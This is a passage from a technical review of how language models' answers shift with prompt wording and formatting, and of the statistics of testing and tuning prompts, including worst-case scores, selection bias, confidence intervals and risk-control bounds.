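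The largest gap given in the paper's abstract is 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. In a later experiment with 320 formats, reported in the same paper, the gap reached 87.6 points for LLaMA-2-70B. For GPT-3.5, the largest gap was 56.2 points but the median was only 6.4, so the extreme figures come from a few tasks. All the prompts contained solved examples, so none of the tests was zero-shot.

Cao and colleagues studied the wording of whole queries rather than their formatting. They built their benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, from a small subset of AlpacaEval, a collection of varied user requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each query, and the researchers read every one and corrected any that had lost meaning or fluency. The paraphrases differ considerably, with an average word-level edit distance of 72% of their length.

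Most of these requests have no single right answer, so the score is a win rate. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's response with a response by GPT-4 Turbo and estimates the probability that the tested model's is better, so 50 means equal quality. The study covered ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5 from November 2023) and six open models. The table gives the lowest, mean and highest scores among each query's eleven wordings, averaged over the queries:

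| Model | Original wording | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 16.32 | 4.42 | 15.27 | 36.60 |
| ChatGPT | 17.46 | 5.44 | 19.96 | 39.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.56 | 4.22 | 21.82 | 45.26 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.61 | 5.42 | 19.52 | 43.54 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 27.48 | 4.83 | 23.97 | 52.05 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.57 | 8.73 | 31.04 | 62.38 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.23 | 9.38 | 29.18 | 54.86 |

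Llama-2-70B-chat beats GPT-4 Turbo slightly more than half the time when every query has the wording that works best for it, and less than one time in ten when every query has the wording that works worst. One query asks whether an email with the subject "Dermatologists don't like her!" is spam. Under the original wording, Llama-2-7B-chat answered that it was likely spam and scored 0.99 out of 1. When a paraphrase asked it to examine the "email topic" instead, it answered that the email was probably legitimate and scored 0.0005.

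To see how far the worst score depends on the number of wordings, the researchers averaged it for Llama-2-70B-chat over every possible selection of a given size:

| Wordings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score | 29.18 | 21.01 | 17.48 | 13.95 | 11.19 | 9.93 | 9.38 |

They conclude that ten paraphrases are enough because the curve flattens, but the eleventh wording still lowers accuracy by more than half a point. Three wordings already produce more than half of the total drop, so even a small test is worth running.

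Randomness may also account for some of the gap between the worst and best scores. If the decoding or the judge varies at all, eleven runs of the same query would also get different scores, and taking the minimum for every query would pick out the runs that scored low by chance. Cao and colleagues report no error bars. Running each original query eleven times and scoring the runs in the same way would show how much of the 45-point gap comes from the wording.

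### Trying to predict the bad wordings

If testers could recognise a bad wording in advance, they could avoid it without running the model. Cao and colleagues first checked whether different models have the same worst wording. The three Llama models shared a worst wording for only 2% of queries, and the two Gemma models for 13%. With eleven wordings, chance would give about 0.8% for three models and 9% for two, so the worst wordings of models in the same family match only slightly more often than chance.

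The researchers also compared full rankings of the wordings, using Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all models rank them identically. It averaged 0.443 for the Llama models, 0.548 for the Gemma models and 0.238 for all seven. They describe the agreement within families as moderate, but this overstates it, because $W$ depends on the number of models $m$ and random rankings average $1/m$. The average rank correlation between pairs of models is easier to interpret:

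$$\bar r=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

This gives 0.16 for Llama, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.11 for all seven, which is close to no agreement at all.

Measurements taken from the model itself did no better. Perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a prompt higher probability, correlated only weakly with score for about 45% of queries, and for the rest the correlation was positive about as often as negative. Earlier work had suggested that models do best on low-perplexity prompts. A measure of how familiar the text was from training also failed. The researchers trained a small network to pick the better of two wordings from the model's internal activations, but its accuracy stayed near 50%. They also asked the models which of two wordings would help them give a better response. Llama-2-70B-chat chose correctly between its best and worst wordings 58.9% of the time, and the other three models tested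 scored between 49.7 and 51.0%.

Each model may have its own weak wordings for reasons that these measures don't capture. But the same results would appear if most of the variation within a query were random, because the models would then have no stable worst wording to predict. A rerun could distinguish the two explanations, since a wording that is truly bad for a model should score near the bottom again.

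### Three remedies

Cao and colleagues tried three ways to raise the worst score. In self-refinement, the model rewrites the query in its own words before answering. In distillation, they trained the model on its own outputs so that its responses to different paraphrases would converge. In voting, they averaged the model's next-word probabilities across all eleven wordings to produce a single response.

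| Model | Score | No remedy | Self-refinement | Distillation | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Worst | 5.42 | 1.05 | 3.89 | 22.35 |
| | Average | 19.52 | 9.48 | 19.31 | 22.35 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Worst | 4.83 | 1.32 | 5.99 | 17.26 |
| | Average | 23.97 | 10.82 | 22.09 | 17.26 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | Worst | 9.38 | 1.02 | 7.99 | 31.36 |
| | Average | 29.18 | 15.65 | 26.44 | 31.36 |

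Self-refinement roughly halved the average scores and also lowered the worst ones, which fits the finding that these models can't identify which wordings work well for them. Distillation made the responses slightly more uniform but lowered the average score for all three models.

Voting raised the 70B model's worst score from 9.38 to 31.36, but it gives only one response for all eleven wordings, so the worst score necessarily equals the average. It is fairer to compare the score after voting with the average score before it. On this comparison, voting raised the score by about 2 points for the 70B model and 3 for the 7B model, and lowered it by almost 7 for the 13B model. Voting also takes several times the computation. In practice, a user would supply one wording and the system would have to write the others, so the final response might still depend on which wording the user chose.

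Later studies also support combining several wordings. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on paraphrased problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For every model, the majority answer across wordings was right 2 to 5 points more often than the answer to an average wording. For 12 of the 13, it was still slightly less accurate than the answer to the original wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested five models that score a robot's progress from images, and averaging their scores over paraphrases of the instruction reduced both inconsistency and error.

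In a variant that needs less computation, the model writes paraphrases of a question and then answers with all of them in its context. Faghih and colleagues report that this improved performance for six of seven models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But GPT-3.5's correct answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. It answered a smaller share of its attempted questions correctly than before. GPT-4o, the only model whose correct answers fell, became more accurate on the questions it attempted. A developer who controls the instruction can instead search for a wording that still works when paraphrased.

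### How much of the spread comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The multiple-choice templates differ in how they introduce the question, whether they label the options with letters or numbers, and how they ask for the answer.

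The usual way to score open models on multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the option labels and count the most probable label as the model's choice. This can record the wrong choice when a template asks for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B", because the model may be about to write "I", and the probability of "B" at that point is a poor indicator of its answer. With this method, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the model wrote out its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether they matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

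Rigid scoring also distorts comparisons between models. With less rigid scoring, the average rank correlation between templates, which measures how consistently they order the four open models, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama-2-7B-chat showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with its standard deviation falling from 0.141 to 0.018, so the lower spread isn't limited to newer models.

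The two methods differ in more than scoring, since only one lets the model write an answer. But results on MATH, a set of competition problems, support the researchers' explanation. The rule-based scorer for MATH simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones, and model rankings were as stable with it as with the judge. A good scoring rule may therefore be enough where answers have a standard form.

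Data from Sclar and colleagues show that the scoring method can strongly affect the result. On a stereotype classification task, a format with colons after the labels scored 4.3% and one without them scored 82.6% when they compared the probabilities of the valid answers. When they instead checked whether the output began with the right answer, the format with colons scored 61.2% and the one without scored 33.2%. Formatting had a large effect under both methods, but which format was worse depended on the method. Median spreads were also higher with the second method, at 12 to 28 points, partly because some formats led the models to write invalid answers. Invalid answers are a real failure if another program has to read the output, and a lenient judge would hide them.

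A model used as a judge also needs testing. Hua and colleagues had three people grade a sample of the answers. Chance-corrected agreement between the people and the judge was 0.98 on ARC-Challenge but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where answers are free phrases about a story. The choice of judge can also affect the spread. For Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation was 0.005 with GPT-4o mini as judge and 0.020 with Gemini itself as judge. A judge's verdicts can also depend on the wording of its instructions, as *JudgeSense* argues, so those instructions should stay the same throughout a test.

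### Stable averages and unstable answers

The human grading gives a different picture from the averages. It covered 50 questions from each benchmark, answered by one model under all 12 templates. Whether the answer was correct stayed the same across every template for 73% of the questions overall:

| Benchmark | Model | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
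| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2-9B | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2-9B | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| GPQA | Gemma-2-9B | 52% |

Hua and colleagues take this as further evidence that templates have little effect. But for about a quarter of the questions, and nearly half on GPQA, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. These gains and losses can again cancel out in the average. The high figure for SimpleQA is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because a question the model always gets wrong counts as stable, and Faghih and colleagues measured GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy on SimpleQA at about 16%. The solved examples in the MATH templates changed along with the wording, so they may account for some of the instability there.

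The larger study by Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves and found the same pattern. They compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across all the wordings:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, most common result | Questions whose result differs | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
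| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

GPT-4o's accuracy on MATH-500 did not change, yet its answers to nearly one question in ten changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The figures for the two factual datasets, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, overstate how often answers changed between right and wrong. Answers in these datasets are graded as right, wrong or not attempted, so a switch from a wrong answer to no answer also counts as a change. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-1.7B had mixed results on 47% of the questions but an accuracy of about 1%, so most of those changes must be between a wrong answer and no answer.

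Weaker models have more borderline questions, so raw instability partly measures ability. Thomas and Thomas controlled for this by using only the 43 theorems that every model judged correctly in the original form. DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong answer to at least one rewording for 4.7% of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 41.9%. All the theorems in the set are true, though, so a model that always answered "true" would look perfectly consistent. Some of the difference may reflect how readily each model answers "true", and adding reworded false statements would test that.

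The findings of Hua and colleagues and Cao and colleagues are therefore compatible, because accuracy can be nearly the same under every wording while the average of each query's lowest score is much lower. Accuracy under each wording matters more to a developer who writes one instruction and keeps it. The average of the lowest scores suits a service whose users write their own queries, because each user gets one answer to one wording and isn't helped by good average accuracy on other people's queries.

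### What makes a model less sensitive

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for instability inside the model's processing. They measured how combinations of words in a question affect the model's confidence in the right answer. "Green hand", for example, means "beginner", and neither word has that effect alone. To isolate such an effect, they replaced different subsets of the words with a mask and computed

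$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(x_{S'})$$

Here $S$ is a set of words, and $v(x_{S'})$ is the log-odds of the right answer when only the words in $S'$ are visible. The interaction between two words $a$ and $b$ is $v(ab)-v(a)-v(b)+v(\varnothing)$, the effect of showing both words minus the sum of their separate effects.

They then changed the letter case and separators of the template, left the question alone, and measured how much the stronger effects changed. For an effect that goes from $I$ to $I'$, the relative change is

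$$\frac{|I-I'|}{(|I|+|I'|)/2}$$

which runs from 0 for no change to 2 when the sign reverses. The average over questions and pairs of templates is the model's sensitivity score. Among 50 open models, it ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest score is high. An effect that kept its sign would have to grow or shrink by a factor of about 4.5 to produce it. Most of the effects were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same.

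Four things went with lower scores:

- **Instruction tuning.** Almost all models tuned to follow instructions scored lower than the base models they came from.
- **Size.** Within a series, larger models scored lower.
- **Dense architecture.** Models that use all their parameters for every word scored lower than mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only some of their parts. This held even when the number of parameters in use was similar.
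- **Solved examples.** For most models, the largest drop came with the first example, and further ones added less.

The last result is directly relevant to zero-shot instructions because it suggests that a model given no examples is more sensitive to changes in the template. All four patterns also held for open-ended tasks and for full paraphrases. The score falls as answers become more consistent, but it comes from sentences with words masked out, which users never send. It is more useful for comparing kinds of model than for judging whether a particular instruction is reliable.

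Faghih and colleagues also found that larger Qwen 3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, gave more consistent results. Cao and colleagues concluded that size doesn't improve robustness, because the standard deviation across wordings was 13.3 for Llama-2-7B-chat and 15.6 for the 70B version. But if a model nearly always loses to GPT-4 Turbo, its score has little room to vary. As a share of the average score, the standard deviation fell from 68% for the 7B model to 53% for the 70B model, which is in line with the other two studies.

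Step-by-step reasoning seems to help on questions with a definite answer. It made the Qwen 3 models more accurate and more consistent, though they were still quite unstable. On a set of harder theorems, Thomas and Thomas found that the two reasoning models they tested, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, were the least affected by rewording. Reasoning helps less reliably in scoring robot behaviour, where *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* reports that it made GPT-5.1 more robust to paraphrase and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less robust.

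### Tests on models from late 2026

*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) tested how rewording a prompt changes current models' answers, though it did not measure accuracy. It asked ten models to describe a creature from an alien planet, and three model judges counted how many of ten features, such as its way of moving, differed from those of Earth animals. Across six wordings of the request, the average count ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra. The typical difference in average count between two wordings was 1.21, averaged over the models.

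Noise explains part of this. Each model wrote only ten descriptions per paraphrase, and if those scores varied as much as they did under the original prompt, chance alone would produce an average difference of roughly 0.6. Chance is a less likely explanation for the largest shift, where asking for "an organism" instead of "a creature" raised the score of all ten models, by 2.4 points on average. An organism can be a plant or a microbe, so the models may have responded sensibly to a slightly different request. The researchers wrote the paraphrases by hand and avoided words such as "animal" that would narrow the category, but widening it may have had the same kind of effect.

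*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a stricter check on rewording and found no reliable effect. In the study, models choose between two first actions when a living being and an object are both at risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded each of the 285 questions, with instructions to keep every number, condition and option. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then checked each rewrite's meaning, constraints and fluency, and whether its wording had changed substantially. The researchers dropped any rewrite that either model objected to, which left 262. On these, the four tested models showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they attended to the living being first. This result covers overall rates, so individual answers may still have changed in both directions.

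## Estimating worst-case accuracy from a finite test

Tuning an instruction can change many individual answers while leaving average accuracy almost the same, just as rewording can. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, compared every test item before and after tuning. They call an item that goes from wrong to right a recovery, and one that goes from right to wrong a regression. With $R$ recoveries and $G$ regressions, the net change and the churn are

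$$N=R-G,\qquad C=R+G$$

Accuracy reflects only the net change, but users who relied on an answer that tuning broke will notice the regression.

### What tuning changed, item by item

The optimiser in this study, RFDPO, has GPT-5 rewrite a prompt up to three times. It shows GPT-5 every success and failure on one set of examples. From the second round, it also shows which answers, in this set and the validation set, were newly right or newly wrong after the last rewrite. GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-4.1 Mini (2025) answered the questions. The five benchmarks covered deciding whether courtroom statements are hearsay, competition mathematics (AIME), following checkable constraints (IFBench), removing private details from requests (PUPA) and exam questions in six subjects (MMLU).

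| Benchmark and model | Test items | Before | After | Recoveries | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 71.4% | 69.4% | 8 | 9 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 71.4% | 73.5% | 7 | 6 |
| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 3 | 4 |
| IFBench, GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 40.5% | 45.2% | 6 | 4 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 42.9% | 66.7% | 12 | 2 |
| PUPA, GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 55.3% | 65.8% | 7 | 3 |
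| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 44.7% | 71.1% | 10 | 0 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 75.1% | 77.2% | 31 | 23 |
| MMLU, GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 81.0% | 83.3% | 17 | 8 |

On the hearsay questions, GPT-4o-mini got one fewer item right after tuning, but 17 of its 49 results changed. In five of the nine rows, the number of changed results was at least five times the net change in correct answers.

Some results would change between runs even if the prompt stayed the same. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on the 42 IFBench items, one result changed, compared with ten after the prompt edit shown in the table. On AIME, the model solved four problems in one run and three in another with the same prompt. They did not run this check on the hearsay questions, so it is unknown how many of the 17 changes there came from the new prompt.

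Churn also determines how precisely a test can measure a change in accuracy. For $n$ items, the standard error of the change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{C-\frac{N^2}{n}}$$

Chance is an unlikely explanation for a net change only if the change exceeds roughly $2\sqrt{C}$ items, which is about eight items for a churn of 17. McNemar's test of whether recoveries and regressions are equally likely gives a p-value below 0.05 in only two of the nine rows, GPT-4.1 Mini on IFBench and on PUPA. The other seven results are compatible with tuning having no effect on accuracy.

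Seventeen runs returned an edited prompt, counting each MMLU subject as its own run. Their accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 points on test, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. That ratio is imprecise because the study used a single random seed and validation sets of 14 to 32 items. It also depends heavily on the two clear successes. Without them, the average gains are 6.4 points on validation and 2.5 on test. In three runs validation accuracy rose and test accuracy fell, each time by one item.

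Part of the validation gain may come from rules that GPT-5 fitted to the items it saw. A separate diagnostic on 64 hearsay questions, using an earlier version of the optimiser, shows how large this effect can be. Accuracy on those questions rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when GPT-5 did not see them, and to 95.3% when it received them as feedback. The 95.3% figure is almost useless for estimating accuracy on new cases. A developer who revises the instruction by hand after reading the test errors creates the same problem, though more slowly.

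### Two opposite biases

The lowest group score on a test can mislead even if the optimiser never sees the items. Suppose an instruction is truly 80% accurate on each of ten groups, and the test has 50 items per group. Each group's score has a standard error of 5.7 points, and the lowest of the ten will average about 71%. A developer could spend weeks on this apparent weakness, although no group is really worse. The lowest score would average about 76% with 200 items per group and 77% with 500. Adding groups increases the bias, and with 50 groups of 50 items the lowest score would average about 67%.

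Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the usual measures of the gap between groups have this problem. For the variance of scores across groups, they give an exact expression:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}]=\text{true variance}+\text{average sampling variance}$$

In the example, the true variance is zero, but the observed scores typically have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance corrects the estimate. Bootstrapping, which draws repeated samples from the test data to estimate uncertainty, doesn't solve the problem, because each sample adds noise and the intervals often miss the true value. On a standard income dataset, differences between groups were significant under the uncorrected measures but not under the corrected one.

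The same bias affects the lowest score over several wordings, such as those in RobustAlpacaEval.

Choosing the instruction with the highest validation score biases that score upwards, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose a search compares 25 instructions on 20 validation items, the number used in DRO-InstructZero, and all 25 are truly 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average about 95%. On another dataset, the chosen instruction's accuracy will fall by about 15 points on average even if that dataset is no harder, and the developer may blame a distribution shift.

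A developer who picks the instruction with the highest worst-group score combines the two biases. If 25 instructions are tested on ten groups of 50 items, true accuracy is 80% for every instruction and group, and errors are independent, the chosen instruction's lowest group score will be about 77%. On a fresh test of the same size, it will be about 71%. Both figures underestimate the true accuracy, and the six-point drop occurs only because the chosen instruction was lucky on the first test.

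### When the instructions share the same items

In practice, errors are correlated across instructions because every instruction is tested on the same questions. Suppose the model gets the same 70% of items right and the same 10% wrong under all 25 instructions, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 20%. Its accuracy under each instruction is still 80%, but the highest of the 25 scores on a 20-item test now averages about 88% instead of 95%. An unusually easy set of items raises every score together, so an instruction can come out ahead by luck only on items where the results differ between instructions.

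Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate these two kinds of error. On a fresh set of items, their model implies that the best of $K$ candidates appears better than it is by an average of

$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

Here $e$ is the standard deviation of the error specific to each candidate, $s$ is the spread of the candidates' true accuracies, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. The error common to all candidates does not appear in the formula. For two equally accurate instructions whose correctness differs on a share $d$ of the items, $e^2=d/(2n)$. The bias is therefore smaller when the instructions make similar errors, when their true accuracies differ widely, or when there are many items. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set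 Overuse* (2019) found that similar errors among image classifiers also slowed overfitting to a reused test set.

The formula no longer holds once a search reuses its validation items, because the current best instruction's score is already partly due to luck. Hu and Tang measured the effect by having Qwen2.5 models rewrite their own instructions for 20 rounds. The final validation score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points with 16 validation items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

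They found the same pattern in GEPA, the optimiser described earlier, with Qwen3.5-4B as the model. The tasks were GSM8K, sorting questions by type (TREC) and sorting bank customers' messages by purpose (Banking77). These are the gains with 16 validation items:

| Task and starting prompt | Gain on validation | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, simple | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77, simple | 18.8 | 1.2 |
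| GSM8K, simple | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| TREC, already tuned | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Banking77, already tuned | 25.0 | 4.1 |

The validation score is most misleading when the starting prompt is already good, because there is little real improvement left to find. With 256 validation items, the tuned prompts gained 3.0 and 3.7 points on validation, but 0.8 and 1.9 on held-out items.

More validation items always made the reported gain more accurate, but did not always produce a better instruction. With MIPROv2 on TREC, 256 items gave a held-out gain of 11.4 points, and 16 items gave 5.8. With GEPA, the held-out gain did not grow with more items, perhaps because smaller validation sets let it try many more prompts within the same budget. Requiring statistical significance before accepting each rewrite did not help. On TREC, this rule lowered the final gain by 7.4 points for one model and 12.3 for another,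 because it rejected too many real improvements.

### Designing the test

A fresh test set removes the selection bias. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this bias arises even though tuning a prompt trains no model, because the prompt is chosen and measured on the same labels. The fresh set can be small. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items, which took a tenth of the resources used for the search. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real gains, so 64 items are enough to show that a large reported gain is false, but too few to confirm a small real gain.

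Other studies show what happens without this check. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each scored 16 out of 24 on development items but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out items. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), improvements of five to seven points on 20 medical consultations disappeared on 47 others. One of those improvements came from eight wins and three losses, which chance would often produce (p = 0.23).

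The lowest of ten noisy scores is, on average, below the true minimum, even when the scores come from fresh data. One solution is to split the test in half, use one half to find the weakest group, and measure that group's accuracy on the other half. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen group, although another group may truly be weaker.

Every group also needs a confidence interval. For a group with 80% accuracy on 50 items, the usual 95% interval is about 11 points either way. For all ten intervals to contain their groups' true accuracies with 95% probability, each must be wider, at about 16 points either way for this group. The true worst-group accuracy then lies between the smallest of the lower limits and the smallest of the upper limits. If the lowest group shows 71% and has both of these limits, the range runs from roughly 53% to 89%, and a developer who sees it is less likely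 to act on the 71%.

The developer should choose the groups and wordings before the test. Systems should then be compared using the same number of wordings and, as far as possible, the same number of items per group.

If a test asks 50 questions in ten wordings each, the answers to one question's paraphrases tend to be right or wrong together, so treating all 500 answers as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions. The same problem arises when several questions share a passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this on DROP raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

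Running each question several times reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers. Miller calculates that, if question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance of the accuracy estimate by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers cannot cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. He advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to reduce noise, because this can change the accuracy itself. Anyone judging an optimiser rather than one instruction should also repeat the search, because its results vary from run to run.

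### How many items does a ten-point gap need?

Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a true difference of $\Delta$. With one answer per item, it is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,v}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the difference in scores for one item, and the acceptable error rates determine the $z$ terms. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the bracketed term squared is 7.85.

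Two groups contain different items, so $v$ is the sum of the two groups' variances. For accuracies of 80% and 70%, $v$ is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37, which gives about 290 items per group. When two instructions are tested on the same items, $v$ is the share of items answered correctly under only one of the instructions, minus $\Delta^2$.

| Comparison with a ten-point gap | Items per group |
|---|---|
| Two groups, one planned comparison | 290 |
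| Two groups, corrected for ten comparisons | 490 |
| Two instructions on the same items, 20% of results differ | 150 |
| Two instructions on the same items, 35% of results differ | 270 |

A test of ten groups therefore needs about 2,900 items, or 4,900 with the correction. With 50 items per group, a single comparison can reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more.

Pairing the results on the same items always makes sense, but it loses most of its benefit when many individual results change. On the hearsay questions, tuning changed 27 to 35% of the results, so a paired test would need 200 to 270 items to detect a ten-point change, but the actual test had 49.

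*evalci* (2026) is a Python library that calculates paired tests, intervals and corrections for multiple comparisons. When it was applied to a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction.

### What Prompt Risk Control guarantees

Confidence intervals for a few planned comparisons do not cover a search over many instructions. Prompt Risk Control, the method of Zollo and colleagues, gives a guarantee that holds for all the candidates at once. It works as follows:

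1. The developer lists the candidate prompts and chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each response, such as a toxicity score or simply 1 for a wrong answer.
2. The developer chooses a risk measure, which summarises the losses over the whole population. It can be the mean, a quantile, a tail average or a measure of inequality. The developer also sets the highest acceptable risk, $\alpha$, and an acceptable probability that the guarantee fails, $\delta$.
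3. The model answers every validation input under every prompt.
4. For each prompt, the method calculates an upper bound on the risk, with a correction for the number of prompts.
5. It returns the prompts whose bound is below $\alpha$. The developer can choose the best of these by average score, using the same validation data.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every returned prompt has a true risk of at most $\alpha$. The developer can reuse the same data to choose among these prompts because the guarantee covers all of them.

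For plain accuracy, the simplest such bound is Hoeffding's inequality. With $M$ prompts and $n$ validation items, it guarantees for all prompts together that

$$\mathrm{Acc}(v;P)\ \ge\ \widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}(v)-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}(v)$ is the observed accuracy. For the best of 25 instructions on 20 items, with $\delta=0.05$, the square root is 39 points. An observed 95% therefore guarantees only 56%. With 500 items, the margin is 8 points. Zollo and colleagues prefer a tighter bound, which stayed close to the observed error in their tests on code generation.

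The bound can also cover worst-group accuracy if the developer treats each combination of prompt and group as a separate test. With 25 prompts, ten groups and 290 items per group, Hoeffding's margin is about 12 points for every group.

In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts for Flan-T5-XXL, a 2022 Google model, on 3,500 user queries. They wanted 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses would have a toxicity score of at most 0.05. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness exceeded the limit on held-out data, while the one Prompt Risk Control chose stayed within it. The limit applies to the whole population of responses, so it doesn't protect any particular user or unspecified group. The method may also return no prompt if the model isn't good enough.

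### Extending the guarantee to shifted data

The basic guarantee assumes that validation examples are independent draws from the distribution the system will meet after release. Zollo and colleagues extend it to covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to any given input does not. Their example is a hospital that has another hospital's clinical notes with human-written summaries, but only unlabelled notes of its own. The developer needs labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. The extension has five steps:

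1. A classifier learns to tell source inputs from target inputs. Its output gives an estimate, with an interval, of how much more common each input is in the target than in the source. This ratio is the input's weight.
2. The method keeps each labelled source example with a probability proportional to its weight, so the remaining examples resemble the target.
3. It calculates an upper bound on the losses for those examples.
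4. It loosens the bound to allow for errors in the estimated weights.
5. It uses the loosened bound to calculate the chosen risk measure.

The researchers tested one fixed prompt on a shift from ordinary chatbot queries to deliberately harmful ones, using about 40,000 of each. The median toxicity on the harmful queries was 0.00083. The ordinary bound of 0.00078 was slightly too low. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was about 19 times the true value, and its confidence level was 90% because both the weights and the losses could be wrong. The corrected bound was still useful for toxicity because 0.015 is a very low score. For an error rate of 10%, a bound this loose would be useless because it would exceed 100%.

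Anyone implementing the correction should check the formula in the paper's appendix. The fourth step sets a lower limit on the share of responses below each loss value, but the printed formula takes the minimum of that limit and zero, which is never above zero and so guarantees nothing. The formula should presumably take the maximum.

Many of the shifts described earlier break the extension's assumptions. Because it only reweights source examples, it can't cover inputs that the source lacks, such as seven-object puzzles. It also assumes that the correct answer to a given input stays the same, but in the sentiment data a lukewarm review may be neutral on Yelp and positive or negative on Flipkart. The extension suits changes in proportion, such as more flu cases in winter, where the source already contains examples of everything in the target.

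### Bounds for prompts that a search writes

Prompt Risk Control needs a list of candidates that the developer fixed before seeing the validation results. An optimiser such as GEPA writes new prompts in response to those results, so the number of prompts it could have produced is enormous. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use a type of bound called PAC-Bayes, which covers every possible prompt. In the standard form for a single chosen prompt $v$ and $m$ examples, it is roughly

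$$\text{true error}\ \le\ \text{observed error}+\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\pi(v)+\ln(m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $\pi(v)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the text of the prompt before it is given the labelled examples. The correction for 25 prompts divides the permitted failure probability equally among them, while this bound gives a larger share to prompts with a higher $\pi(v)$. A short, natural prompt therefore has a much tighter bound than a long list of special rules.

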